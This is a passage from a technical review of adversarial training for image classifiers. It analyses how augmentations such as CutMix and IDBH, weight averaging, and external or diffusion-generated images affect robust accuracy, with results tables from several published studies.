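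Augmentation that helps a larger network can make a smaller one underfit. AutoAugment raised final robust accuracy by more than 6 points on the PreAct ResNet-18, but it lowered both clean and robust accuracy on the much smaller WRN-34-1. The best Cutout patch length was 20 pixels on the larger network and 8 on the smaller one. An augmentation that works on one network therefore needs retuning before use on a much smaller or larger one.

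IDBH reduced robust overfitting in a wide network but didn't eliminate it. On WRN-34-10, robust accuracy fell from a peak of 55.83% to 54.01% at the end of training, compared with a fall from 53.42% to 48.22% for the baseline. Li and Spratling reused the ResNet-18 settings because they lacked the resources for another search, so harder settings might reduce the remaining decline. Combining a weaker version of IDBH with AWP nearly eliminated the decline: robust accuracy fell only from 57.88% to 57.68%.

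The gains on other datasets vary. On SVHN, IDBH raised final robust accuracy from 40.86% to 54.09%, but the baseline used no augmentation, so the improvement looks larger than it would against Pad-and-Crop. On TinyImageNet, where IDBH again used the CIFAR-10 settings, the best robust accuracy rose by only 1.1 points and the final robust accuracy by 5.4.

*Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) provides some outside support. Using IDBH with its own training recipe and no weight averaging, it reached 51.54% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at both the best and the final checkpoint. Because the recipe also changed, we can't attribute the lack of decline to IDBH alone.

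### Augmentations that mislead PGD

Some augmentations improve accuracy under PGD without making the network much more robust. An earlier study found that AutoAugment eliminated robust overfitting and greatly improved robustness under PGD. Li and Spratling reproduced the PGD gain, but under AutoAttack on the PreAct ResNet-18, AutoAugment's final checkpoint was only 0.5 points better than the baseline's best one. On WRN-34-1, selecting the checkpoint by PGD accuracy gave the wrong one, which is why AutoAugment's "best" robust accuracy in the table is lower than its final one.

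Yu, Shi and colleagues had the same problem when they augmented only small-loss training images. They used AugMix, which blends several altered copies of the same image, and repeated it until small-loss images made up less than a set share of each batch. With a limit of 60%, final robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 44.44%, compared with 42.01% for plain adversarial training. A limit of 20% raised the best PGD-20 accuracy from 52.17% to 55.99% but lowered the best AutoAttack accuracy from 47.77% to 45.18%, so tuning this augmentation with PGD alone would have selected a less robust network.

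### Choosing augmentations automatically

The right hardness depends on the network, so later methods are designed to need less tuning. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) trains on both simple and complex augmentations of each image and attacks each version separately. The complex versions add diversity, while the simple ones keep part of the training close to the original images, which helps networks too small to learn well from complex versions alone. This requires more attacks per image, so the method limits each attack to two steps.

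*AROID* (2023) trains a second model to choose an augmentation for each image during training. This second model is trained to make the augmentations varied and suitably hard, so they can adapt to what the network can fit at the time. This method could replace a search like Li and Spratling's, in which each of the 80 combinations may need its own adversarial training run.

More recent work still favours mixtures over single operations. *The Power of Many* (2025) finds that individual augmentations generally do little for robustness. It combines several of them with soft labels and reports the highest robustness among augmentation-based methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) tests RandAugment on images that record many wavelengths of light instead of three colours. Rotation alone improved robustness marginally and no other single operation helped consistently,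 but robustness rose steadily as the pool of operations grew.

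## Training with augmentation and weight averaging together

In Rebuffi and colleagues' experiments, CutMix made a network more robust than Pad-and-Crop did, but only when the weights were also averaged. A WRN-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 with CutMix was about a point less robust than one trained with Pad-and-Crop when the weights weren't averaged, and 3 points more robust when they were.

### The recipe

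Their procedure for CIFAR-10 is as follows.

1. Set aside 1,024 of the 50,000 training images.
2. Split the rest into batches of 512 and apply CutMix to each batch, with a patch of random size.
3. Attack the mixed images with 10 PGD steps.
4. Compute the TRADES loss and update the weights. Train for 400 epochs and divide the learning rate by ten once, two thirds of the way through.
5. After each update, add the new weights to the running average, with a decay rate of τ = 0.999.
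6. During training, attack the held-out images with PGD-40 and keep the averaged weights that give the highest robust accuracy.
7. Train a second network in the same way, keep whichever does better on the held-out images, and test it with AA+MT.

The paper gives the initial learning rate as 0.1 but scales it with the batch size, so with batches of 512 it starts at 0.2 and drops to 0.02. The networks use SiLU activations and a weight decay of 0.0005. The attack uses the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each colour value. Anyone reproducing the recipe can probably use ordinary PGD instead, because Rebuffi and colleagues saw no significant difference with PGD at a step size of ε/4.

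Training a WRN-28-10 takes an average of 2.5 hours on 32 cores of Google's TPU v3, a machine-learning chip. That is 80 core-hours per network, or 160 for the two networks in step 7. The attack takes most of this time, and CutMix and weight averaging add very little.

### The hypothesis

Rebuffi and colleagues propose that averaging helps more when successive models in a run stay equally robust. They regard the averaged network as an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are combined. An ensemble works best when its members are about equally good but make different mistakes, so that they can correct each other's errors.

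An augmentation that prevents robust overfitting keeps the later models from getting worse, so it should make weight averaging more useful even if it doesn't make any single model more robust. For averaging to help, the models must be equally robust and fail on different images. The evidence for these two conditions comes from different experiments.

### How much the combination adds

The table shows robust accuracy for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 under AA+MT at 8/255.

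| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pad-and-Crop | 53.66% | 54.44% | 0.78 |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% | about 5.0 |

If the effects of CutMix and weight averaging added up, the combination would reach about 53.3%. The actual result is more than 4 points higher.

The 52.5% figure is inferred from an ensemble result. Rebuffi and colleagues report that an ensemble of two CutMix networks reached 56.35%, 3.82 points better than an individual network, which puts the individual network at 52.53%. Other results in the paper roughly agree. Three unaveraged models from a single run had robust accuracies of 53.17%, 53.06% and 52.93%, which would make the gain from averaging about 4.5 points. In the training curves, measured with PGD-40, CutMix without averaging also peaks about as high as Pad-and-Crop.

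The gain also depends on the patch size. When Rebuffi and colleagues used fixed-size CutMix patches in their preprint, averaging added only 3.14 points.

The 53.66% is also in some doubt. One figure caption gives it as the accuracy of Pad-and-Crop without averaging, but the legend of a MixUp graph lists it as a result with averaging at a mixing rate of zero, which means no MixUp. The caption is more likely right, because the paper's tables consistently give 54.44% for Pad-and-Crop with averaging. If the legend is right, the gain from averaging with Pad-and-Crop is unknown, but CutMix still leads by 3.06 points when both networks use averaging.

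### What the training curves show

Rebuffi and colleagues first tested the hypothesis with MixUp. Without weight averaging, the Pad-and-Crop network's robust accuracy began to fall immediately after the learning-rate drop. The MixUp network's robust accuracy didn't fall, but its best value was clearly lower. With averaging, the MixUp network did better. Its robust accuracy dipped just after the learning-rate drop, then improved until the end of training, while the Pad-and-Crop network's still declined slowly.

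This is good evidence for the hypothesis because the individual MixUp models were worse than the best Pad-and-Crop models, so their quality can't explain why their average was better.

Without weight averaging, Cutout and CutMix reached about the same peak robust accuracy as Pad-and-Crop, but accuracy then fell with Cutout and not with CutMix. With averaging, the CutMix network improved throughout training and ended well above the others.

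CutMix may not keep robust accuracy steady in every setting. In Li and Spratling's experiments, a smaller network trained with CutMix but without weight averaging lost 1.6 points of robust accuracy after its peak. Their training setup was also different, so network size may not be the reason for the drop.

Rebuffi and colleagues also tested weight averaging with external data. They added 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web, using labels from another classifier. The added images eliminated robust overfitting, and averaging still raised robust accuracy.

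That result shows that averaging can help when there is no overfitting, but not that it helps more than when there is overfitting. Gowal and colleagues' earlier sweep of decay rates is the only direct comparison, and it doesn't support the hypothesis, since averaging helped less with external images than without them. This may be because their run with external images was much shorter.

### Ensembles of two networks

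Rebuffi and colleagues showed that combining models improves robustness by training two networks independently and averaging their predictions. A pair trained with Pad-and-Crop reached 55.69%, compared with 54.44% for a single network. A pair trained with CutMix reached 56.35%, the 3.82-point gain mentioned above. They conclude that CutMix produces more varied networks than Pad-and-Crop.

The two gains are not directly comparable because the single Pad-and-Crop network in this comparison uses weight averaging, while the single CutMix network appears not to. The CutMix network's weights cannot have been averaged, since its accuracy would then be 57.50%. If the Pad-and-Crop pair was also trained without averaging, its gain should be measured from 53.66%, which makes it 2.03 points instead of 1.25. CutMix would still gain more, but by less than the paper suggests.

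A single CutMix network with averaged weights (57.50%) was also more robust than the pair of unaveraged ones (56.35%), even though it takes half as much computation to train and run. This makes sense if the average works as an ensemble of many models, but the experiment doesn't test that directly, since two networks trained from different starting points may differ in ways that successive models in one run don't.

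### Three models from one run

Rebuffi and colleagues compared the three unaveraged CutMix models from a single run that had robust accuracies near 53%, saved after 34,000, 36,000 and 38,000 training steps. Of the 10,000 test images, each model failed under attack on an average of 888 that the other two classified correctly, or about 19% of its errors. The models were about equally robust but failed on partly different images, as the hypothesis requires.

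The 888 errors don't determine how much an ensemble would gain. Suppose the three models decide by majority vote. The vote corrects any error that only one model makes, but it can also lose an image that only one model gets right. If each model is alone in being right on *s* images, on average, then

$$\text{gain from voting} = \frac{888 - s}{10{,}000}$$

For example, the vote would be 4.9 points more robust than an average member if *s* = 400, but no more robust if *s* = 888. Rebuffi and colleagues count only the errors. The formula slightly underestimates the vote's robustness, because it assumes that an attacker who can fool two of the models separately can also fool both with the same perturbation.

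The experiment has two other weaknesses. It does not include Pad-and-Crop, whose successive models may differ just as much. The models it compares are also further apart in training than most of the weights in the average. At τ = 0.999, only about 14% of the average comes from weights more than 2,000 steps old, and models a few hundred steps apart probably disagree on fewer images.

### Why averaging weights can resemble averaging predictions

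An ensemble averages predictions, whereas the recipe averages weights. The two give the same result if the network's output is a linear function of its weights. Suppose the averaged weights θ′ combine models θ₁, θ₂ and so on with coefficients $c_t$ that add up to 1. Near θ′, the output of each model is approximately

$$f(\theta_t) \approx f(\theta') + \nabla f(\theta') \cdot (\theta_t - \theta')$$

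Multiplying each line by its coefficient and adding them up gives

$$\sum_t c_t f(\theta_t) \approx f(\theta') + \nabla f(\theta') \cdot \sum_t c_t(\theta_t - \theta') = f(\theta')$$

The last sum is zero because θ′ is the weighted average of the models. Running the averaged network once therefore gives roughly the same output as running every model and averaging their predictions.

Rebuffi and colleagues justify the approximation by noting that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear. But the linearity usually associated with adversarial training is in the input image, and weight averaging needs linearity in the weights. For example, the output $w_2 w_1 x$ is always linear in the input *x*, but it is not jointly linear in the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, because they are multiplied together.

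| First model ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Second model ($w_1$, $w_2$) | Average of the outputs | Output of the averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.1 | 2.1, 1.9 | 3.99*x* | 4*x* |
| 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 3*x* | 4*x* |

The approximation is good only when the models are close together, so it is more likely to hold for neighbouring models from one training run than for networks trained independently.

*Self-Ensemble Adversarial Training for Improved Robustness* (Wang and Wang, 2022) studies the gap between averaging models' weights and averaging their predictions. Its method, SEAT, is the EMA-based method in Hu and colleagues' comparison. The paper proves that the gap is second-order, shrinking with the square of the distance between the models, only if both averages use the same coefficients. It argues from this that SEAT's predictions remain different from the averaged predictions of past models. But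 the theorem uses the EMA's own coefficients, so it supports Rebuffi and colleagues' view that the weight-averaged network closely resembles an ensemble, provided the ensemble gives recent models the same extra weight.

Some practical evidence also suggests that robust networks can be combined through their weights. In *Seasoning Model Soups for Robustness to Adversarial and Natural Distribution Shifts*, Croce, Rebuffi and colleagues (2023) mixed the weights of networks and could smoothly trade robustness under one norm for robustness under another. This smooth trade-off would be hard to explain if mixing weights usually broke the network, though it doesn't require exact linearity.

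### How long the average should be

If the hypothesis is right, averaging weights over more steps should help when robust accuracy stays steady during training and hurt when it declines. Rebuffi and colleagues tested seven decay rates from 0.9 to 0.999, or windows of about 10 to 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose with every increase in the decay rate when they used CutMix, but with Pad-and-Crop it peaked at a decay rate of 0.9925 and then fell.

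The Pad-and-Crop peak at 0.9925 agrees with Gowal and colleagues' earlier sweep once batch size is taken into account. Their best rate was 0.9975, but they used batches of 128 instead of 512. Measured in training images, their best averaging window covered about one epoch, and the window at 0.9925 covers about 1.4.

CutMix did best at the highest rate tested, so an even longer average might work better still.

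Rebuffi and colleagues explain the results of the sweep as a trade-off. A longer average combines more varied models, but with Pad-and-Crop it also includes more models that have already lost robustness. The learning-rate drop is another reason for the results, because a long average keeps less robust weights from before the drop. At τ = 0.999, these weights take about 3,000 steps, or 31 epochs, to fall to 5% of the average. By then the Pad-and-Crop network has started to overfit, while the CutMix network is as robust as before.

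This second reason doesn't depend on the models making different mistakes. The sweep is therefore strong evidence that steady robust accuracy matters, but it doesn't show that diversity does.

Both networks in the main comparison used τ = 0.999, which was the best rate in the sweep for CutMix but not for Pad-and-Crop. Using the best rate for each would make CutMix's 3.06-point lead somewhat smaller.

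### The large gain without any augmentation

Training with no augmentation, not even Pad-and-Crop, gave the result that fits the hypothesis worst. Weight averaging raised robust accuracy in this setting from 42.27% to 49.74%, a larger gain than with any of the augmentations. The table compares the gains that Rebuffi and colleagues report in the paper and, for MixUp and Cutout, in the preprint.

| Augmentation | Gain from averaging | Unaveraged robust accuracy after the learning-rate drop |
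|---|---|---|
| None | 7.47 | – |
| MixUp | up to 5.79 | Steady |
| CutMix | about 5.0 | Steady |
| Cutout | 2.05 | Declines |
| Pad-and-Crop | 0.78 | Declines |

The lower four rows fit the hypothesis, but the first row contradicts it, because a network that sees the same images in every epoch should overfit the most. Rebuffi and colleagues mention this result as a reference point and don't discuss it.

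One possible explanation is that averaging helped before the learning rate dropped. At a high learning rate, random movement in the weights makes each model worse, and averaging removes much of that movement. Gowal and colleagues' averaged network was already fairly robust at this stage. Without augmentation, the network may overfit so quickly that it gains little from the learning-rate drop. Early stopping would then choose a much better model from the averaged run than from the unaveraged run.

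If so, the hypothesis should require only that the models inside the averaging window be about equally robust, whatever happens later in the run. Checking the epochs at which early stopping selected the two networks would test this explanation. If the averaged network came from well after the learning-rate drop, the explanation would be wrong.

Alternatively, averaging may help more when the individual models are worse. Without averaging, the Pad-and-Crop network had the highest or nearly the highest robust accuracy, and it gained the least from averaging. CutMix and MixUp make the training images and labels more random, which may make the weights noisier and give averaging more noise to remove. One could test this by training with CutMix and replacing averaging with a second cut in the learning rate. If that recovered most of the 5 points, it would suggest that averaging helps mainly by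 reducing noise in the weights rather than by combining different models.

### Ensembling or a flatter loss surface

Chen and colleagues instead argue that averaging helps because it flattens the loss surface. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* takes a similar view and observes that most remedies for robust overfitting find flatter minima. But Stutz and colleagues found that averaging alone left their network about as sharp as plain training did.

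Wang and Wang's results may explain the disagreement. They plotted the loss surface of a ResNet-18 around the best individual model, a good SEAT average and a SEAT average that had deteriorated late in training. The surface was smooth around the good average, but around the deteriorated one it was almost as steep as around the individual model. Whether averaging seems to flatten the surface may therefore depend on when in training researchers measure it.

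They also measured how similar successive models were by comparing each model's outputs with those of several earlier models and taking the smallest difference. The models became more alike as training continued, especially after each cut in the learning rate. Once the learning rate was low enough, averaging no longer helped. This supports the ensemble explanation, since an ensemble of nearly identical models can't correct its members' mistakes.

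The finding also suggests why Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe works with a single learning-rate cut. The rate stays at 0.02 for the last third of training, so the models can keep changing. For runs with external images, Rebuffi and colleagues instead lowered the rate gradually to zero and used a shorter average, with τ = 0.995. Models near the end of such a run should be very similar, which may be one reason averaging helps less with external images.

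However, similarity between models can't explain why the averaged network gets worse. If the late models were identical but still as robust as before, their average would be too, so the models themselves must lose robustness. This agrees with Hu and colleagues, who found that averaging alone doesn't slow the decline. They argue that extra training data helps averaging by reducing the number of overfitted models in the average.

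Other averaging methods don't settle the question. *Adversarial Training with Stochastic Weight Average* takes the ensemble view. When training an ordinary ensemble, attacks on individual members are too weak against the whole group, while attacks on the whole group make the members weaker. Averaging the weights of one run avoids this trade-off. *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023) instead aims for a flatter region. It saves the model at regular intervals and chooses how much each saved model counts by minimising adversarial loss on held-out images. This could work because the result is flatter, or because overfitted models count for less.

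The two explanations may largely describe the same thing. If *L* is the loss under attack, *H* its curvature at the averaged weights and $\xi_t = \theta_t - \theta'$ the distance of each model from the average, a second-order approximation gives

$$\sum_t c_t L(\theta_t) - L(\theta') \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_t c_t \, \xi_t^\top H \, \xi_t$$

The left side is how much better the averaged network is than its members. The right side is large when the models are spread out in directions where the loss curves upwards, and zero when they are identical. Models that make different mistakes are spread out in this way, so averaging them lowers the loss. The formula covers only the gain over the members, so if they all move towards worse weights, the average does too.

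A direct test would compare averaging the weights of a set of models with averaging the predictions of those same models, using the same coefficients. Similar robust accuracy would favour the ensemble explanation, while clearly higher accuracy from averaged weights would mean that something else, such as flatness, also matters. Wang and Wang report that SEAT is more robust than an ensemble of predictions from different classifiers, but those classifiers aren't the models whose weights SEAT averages, so the result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

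### Gains across networks, norms and datasets

The recipe's practical value doesn't depend on which explanation is right. The table shows Rebuffi and colleagues' results under AA+MT at the usual radii. Every network uses weight averaging, so the gain measures the effect of using CutMix instead of Pad-and-Crop.

| Dataset, norm | Network | Clean accuracy, Pad-and-Crop → CutMix | Robust accuracy, Pad-and-Crop → CutMix | Robust gain |
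|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 83.12% → 80.57% | 50.52% → 52.28% | 1.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | ResNet-34 | 84.68% → 83.35% | 52.52% → 54.80% | 2.28 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 84.32% → 86.22% | 54.44% → 57.50% | 3.06 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-34-10 | 84.89% → 86.18% | 55.13% → 58.09% | 2.96 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-34-20 | 85.80% → 87.80% | 55.69% → 59.25% | 3.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 86.02% → 87.25% | 57.17% → 60.07% | 2.90 |
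| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 88.60% → 91.35% | 72.56% → 76.12% | 3.56 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 90.90% → 92.43% | 74.50% → 76.66% | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 59.05% → 62.97% | 28.75% → 30.50% | 1.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 59.65% → 65.76% | 30.62% → 33.24% | 2.62 |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 92.87% → 94.52% | 56.83% → 57.32% | 0.49 |
| TinyImageNet, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 53.27% → 53.69% | 21.83% → 23.83% | 2.00 |

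CutMix raised robust accuracy in every setting. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, a WRN-28-10 trained with CutMix was slightly more robust than a WRN-70-16 trained with Pad-and-Crop, even though the WRN-70-16 has more than seven times as many weights.

CutMix improved clean accuracy on all the wide networks but lowered it by 2.6 points on ResNet-18 and by 1.3 on ResNet-34. The smaller networks probably can't fit the mixed images as well, which would also explain why their robust accuracy improved less.

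The SVHN gain is uncertain. It is only slightly larger than the 0.39-point spread between ten Pad-and-Crop runs on CIFAR-10, and each SVHN result comes from the better of two networks.

The gains don't seem to come from misleading the attack. For the WRN-70-16 with CutMix, AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left robust accuracy at 62.65%, and its targeted attack lowered it to 60.07%. FAB and Square Attack did not lower it further. Rebuffi and colleagues also ran the cross-entropy attack with up to 1,000 steps, and robust accuracy stopped changing after about 50.

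Like CutMix, Li and Spratling's IDBH augmentation works well with weight averaging. They report that IDBH alone roughly matched the best regularisation methods, and that with averaging it produced considerably more robust models than almost all of them.

### Why the headline gain has three values

The paper gives three different figures for the WRN-70-16's improvement in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, 2.87, 2.90 and 2.93 points, because the baseline changes. The new network's robust accuracy is 60.07% each time.

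| Baseline with Pad-and-Crop | Test | Robust accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues' published network | AutoAttack | 57.20% | 2.87 |
| Network retrained by Rebuffi and colleagues | AA+MT | 57.17% | 2.90 |
| Gowal and colleagues' published network | AA+MT | 57.14% | 2.93 |

The differences amount to a few test images out of 10,000, too few to matter in practice. The 2.90-point gain is the best estimate of what CutMix adds, because both networks had the same training schedule. One of the paper's tables labels the 57.14% network as retrained, but its clean accuracy of 85.29% is that of the published network. The ℓ2 baseline for WRN-70-16 is probably mislabelled in the same way, since the preprint attributes it to Gowal and colleagues. The 2.16-point gain over that baseline may therefore come partly from the longer training schedule as well as from CutMix.

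## Adding unlabelled and generated images

CutMix and the other augmentations only alter images already in the training set. Adding new images raises robust accuracy much further. The table shows AutoAttack results from Gowal and colleagues (2020), who trained a WRN-70-16 with and without extra photographs from the web.

| Dataset, norm | Original images only | With external images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
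| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 57.20% | 65.88% | 8.68 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 74.50% | 80.53% | 6.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 30.03% | 36.88% | 6.85 |

On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the gain is about three times what CutMix added to a network of the same size.

### Why robustness takes more images

A simplified case shows why robust accuracy needs more data than clean accuracy. Suppose each of an image's *d* values is +μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. A simple classifier flips the signs of the second class's images, averages all *n* training images and uses the result as its weights. Each weight is then μ plus an error of about σ/√*n*.

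On a clean image, the errors in different weights push the score in random directions and largely cancel out. An attacker can shift every value in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, so under attack the errors add up. Ignoring constant factors, the number of training images needed is

$$n_{\text{clean}} \gtrsim \frac{\sigma^4}{d\,\mu^4}, \qquad n_{\text{robust}} \gtrsim \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{\mu^4}$$

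More values per image make high clean accuracy easier to reach but don't help robust accuracy. With *d* = 3,072, μ = 1, σ = 7.4 and ε = 0.5, a single training image gives about 84% clean accuracy and 2% robust accuracy. Reaching 84% robust accuracy takes about 23 images.

Rebuffi and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Schmidt and colleagues that the data needed for robustness grows polynomially with the number of input values, *d*. In the example, if the noise grows with *d* so that one image is always just enough for clean accuracy, the number of images needed for robust accuracy grows with √*d*.

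This explains why robust accuracy is so much lower on new images than on training images, but not why robust accuracy on new images falls partway through training. That fall has more to do with memorisation, which is harder with a larger training set.

### Selecting, labelling and mixing external images

The external images for CIFAR-10 come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself was drawn. Most of its pictures show none of the ten classes, and none has a reliable label. Gowal and colleagues followed a procedure that Carmon and colleagues introduced in 2019:

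1. Train an ordinary, non-robust classifier on CIFAR-10. Theirs had a clean accuracy of 95.86%.
2. Remove copies of CIFAR-10 test images from the collection.
3. Score the remaining images with the classifier and keep the highest-scoring ones for each class, in equal numbers.
4. Label each image with the class that the classifier predicts, called a pseudo-label.
5. Fill a fixed share α of every training batch with original images and the rest with new ones, and attack them all.

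The training loss is then

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{added}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta), g(x))\Big]$$

where *g* is the ordinary classifier. It doesn't need to be robust, because it only ever labels unattacked images.

Gowal and colleagues compared four sets of external images, each time using plain adversarial training on a WRN-28-10 for the same number of steps.

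| External images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AA+MT |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000, Carmon and colleagues' set | 90.93% | 58.41% |
| 200,000, newly selected | 90.95% | 57.29% |
| 500,000, newly selected | 90.68% | 59.12% |
| 1,000,000, newly selected | 91.00% | 58.89% |

Going from 200,000 to 500,000 images gained 1.83 points. Gowal and colleagues interpret the small drop at one million as a sign that the lower-scoring images fit the ten classes less well. But the 0.23-point drop could be chance, since ten identical runs with Carmon and colleagues' set had a spread of 0.25 points. The 0.71-point difference between the two sets of 500,000 is less likely to be chance, and it suggests that the choice of labelling classifier matters even when the procedure is otherwise the same.

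The mixing ratio matters about as much. With half of each batch from CIFAR-10 and half from 500,000 external images, the network trains on each original image ten times as often as each external one. A ratio of three original images to seven external ones reduced this to about four times and raised robust accuracy by 0.95 points. Larger shares of original images gradually lowered robust accuracy to the level without external data. Label smoothing, which might have compensated for wrong pseudo-labels, didn't help.

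### Whether the decline disappears

Adding Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images eliminated robust overfitting in Rebuffi and colleagues' WRN-28-10, but the problem seems to have persisted when Rice and colleagues added the same images to the training of a ResNet-18. The ResNet-18's robust accuracy peaked at 59.8% but averaged 52.9% over the last five epochs.

Most of this fall comes from large swings between epochs. Late in training, robust test accuracy ranged over almost 10 points, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five epochs, although training accuracy was nearly flat. The smoothed curve stayed fairly flat, so Rice and colleagues concluded that the network didn't overfit severely.

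The swings are far larger than the test's standard error of about 0.5 points, so some checkpoints were much more robust than others. Early stopping was therefore worth using even without a lasting decline.

Rice and colleagues attribute the swings to the added images. Their batches of 128 may also have contributed, since small batches make the weight updates noisier. Rebuffi and colleagues used batches of 1,024 and a larger network.

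### Images from a generative model

Many image-classification problems have no large collection of similar photographs to draw on. Rebuffi and colleagues therefore tested images from generative models that had seen only the CIFAR-10 training set. They compared three:

- **BigGAN** trains a generator against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones.
- **VDVAE**, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress images into codes and rebuild them. It makes new images from random codes.
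- **DDPM**, a diffusion model, learns to remove noise from images. It makes new ones by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

They sampled 5 million images from each model and used an ordinary WRN-28-10 with 95.68% clean accuracy to label and score them. They kept the 100,000 highest-scoring images in each class, for a set of 1 million.

It may seem odd that these images help, since the generator and the labelling classifier both learned from the same 50,000 photographs. Rebuffi and colleagues give three conditions that are together sufficient if network size and computation are unlimited:

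1. The labelling classifier is accurate on clean images.
2. The generator rarely produces adversarial examples for that classifier by chance.
3. The generator has some chance of producing any real image.

The first condition suggests that the extra images help by making correct answers robust around more images. The ordinary classifier already labels most clean images correctly, but a small perturbation can change its answer. Adversarial training makes the new network give the same answer everywhere within the perturbation radius of each training image. Extending this to more of the space of possible images requires many different training images, but no new human labels.

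### The nearest-neighbour test

The preprint's nearest-neighbour test, which showed that most augmented images were close to the training set, also covered external and generated images. The table also gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures the statistical distance between a set of images and real ones (lower is better), and the gain in robust accuracy on a WRN-28-10. "Gaussian" is a crude generator that fits one normal distribution to the pixel values of each class.

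| Source | Nearest to a training image | Nearest to a test image | Nearest to the same source | FID | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External images | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% | 2.80 | 8.61 |
| DDPM | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% | 6.84 | 6.29 |
| BigGAN | 11.53% | 10.51% | 77.96% | 13.78 | 1.55 |
| VDVAE | 6.71% | 5.76% | 87.53% | 26.44 | 1.07 |
| Gaussian | 0.73% | 0.72% | 98.55% | 117.62 | 0.93 |

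Ideally, the nearest neighbour of an image from a given source would be equally likely to come from the training set, the test set or the same source. If too many come from the same source, its images are unlike real ones or too similar to each other. The external images come closest to the ideal, and DDPM is the best of the generators. But FID ranks the sources in the same order, so this comparison can't show whether diversity or realism matters more.

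The test also roughly checks whether a generator copies its training images. If it did, its images would have many more neighbours in the training set than in the test set. For DDPM, the difference is only 1.63 percentage points. The comparison included only a fifth of the training images, so even if copying caused the whole difference, only about 8% of DDPM's images would be near-copies.

Only the DDPM images prevented robust overfitting. Images from the other generators slightly raised the best robust accuracy, but robust accuracy still declined after the learning rate dropped. Training on the million DDPM images alone gave higher robust accuracy than training on the 50,000 real photographs alone.

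### Results with diffusion images

The table shows the preprint's robust accuracies under AA+MT. All the networks use weight averaging. For CIFAR-100 and SVHN, Rebuffi and colleagues trained a separate DDPM on each dataset.

| Dataset, norm | Network | Pad-and-Crop | With diffusion images | With diffusion images and CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 54.44% | 60.73% | 60.73% |
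| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 57.14% | 63.58% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-28-10 | 72.56% | 77.37% | 78.69% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WRN-70-16 | 74.50% | 78.31% | 80.38% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 28.75% | 31.23% | 32.85% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WRN-70-16 | 30.62% | 33.93% | 35.28% |
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | WRN-28-10 | 56.83% | 60.90% | 61.09% |

Adding images generated by diffusion models helped in every setting. On SVHN the gain was 4.07 points, compared with only 0.49 from CutMix alone. The gain on CIFAR-100 was smaller than on CIFAR-10, perhaps because the classifier used to label the CIFAR-100 images had a clean accuracy of only 79.98%, so more of the pseudo-labels were wrong.

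The runs with diffusion images lasted 800 epochs instead of 400, but the extra training probably doesn't explain the gains. In a later experiment without generated images, extending the run from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best checkpoint's robust accuracy from 54.57% to 53.13%.

DeepMind's researchers later split the preprint into two papers. The second, *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021), increased the number of diffusion images to 100 million. It reached 63.38% robust accuracy with a WRN-28-10 and 66.11% with a WRN-70-16, in runs of 2,000 epochs. Each run processes 100 million images in total, including repeats of the originals, so the network trains on each generated image less than once on average.

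### Better diffusion models

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. They otherwise kept most of the DeepMind recipe, including TRADES and weight averaging with τ = 0.995. Their version of EDM is class-conditional, so it generates an image for a requested class, and that class serves as the label. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under AutoAttack at 8/255.

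| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.27% | 67.17% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 400 | 91.98% | 65.54% |
| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 800 | 92.58% | 67.92% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

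The best network's robust accuracy is 4.58 points higher than that of the 2021 WRN-70-16, which was trained with the same batch size and number of epochs but twice as many generated images. It also beats the best earlier network that used external photographs, which reached 66.58%. The same approach reached 84.86% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100.

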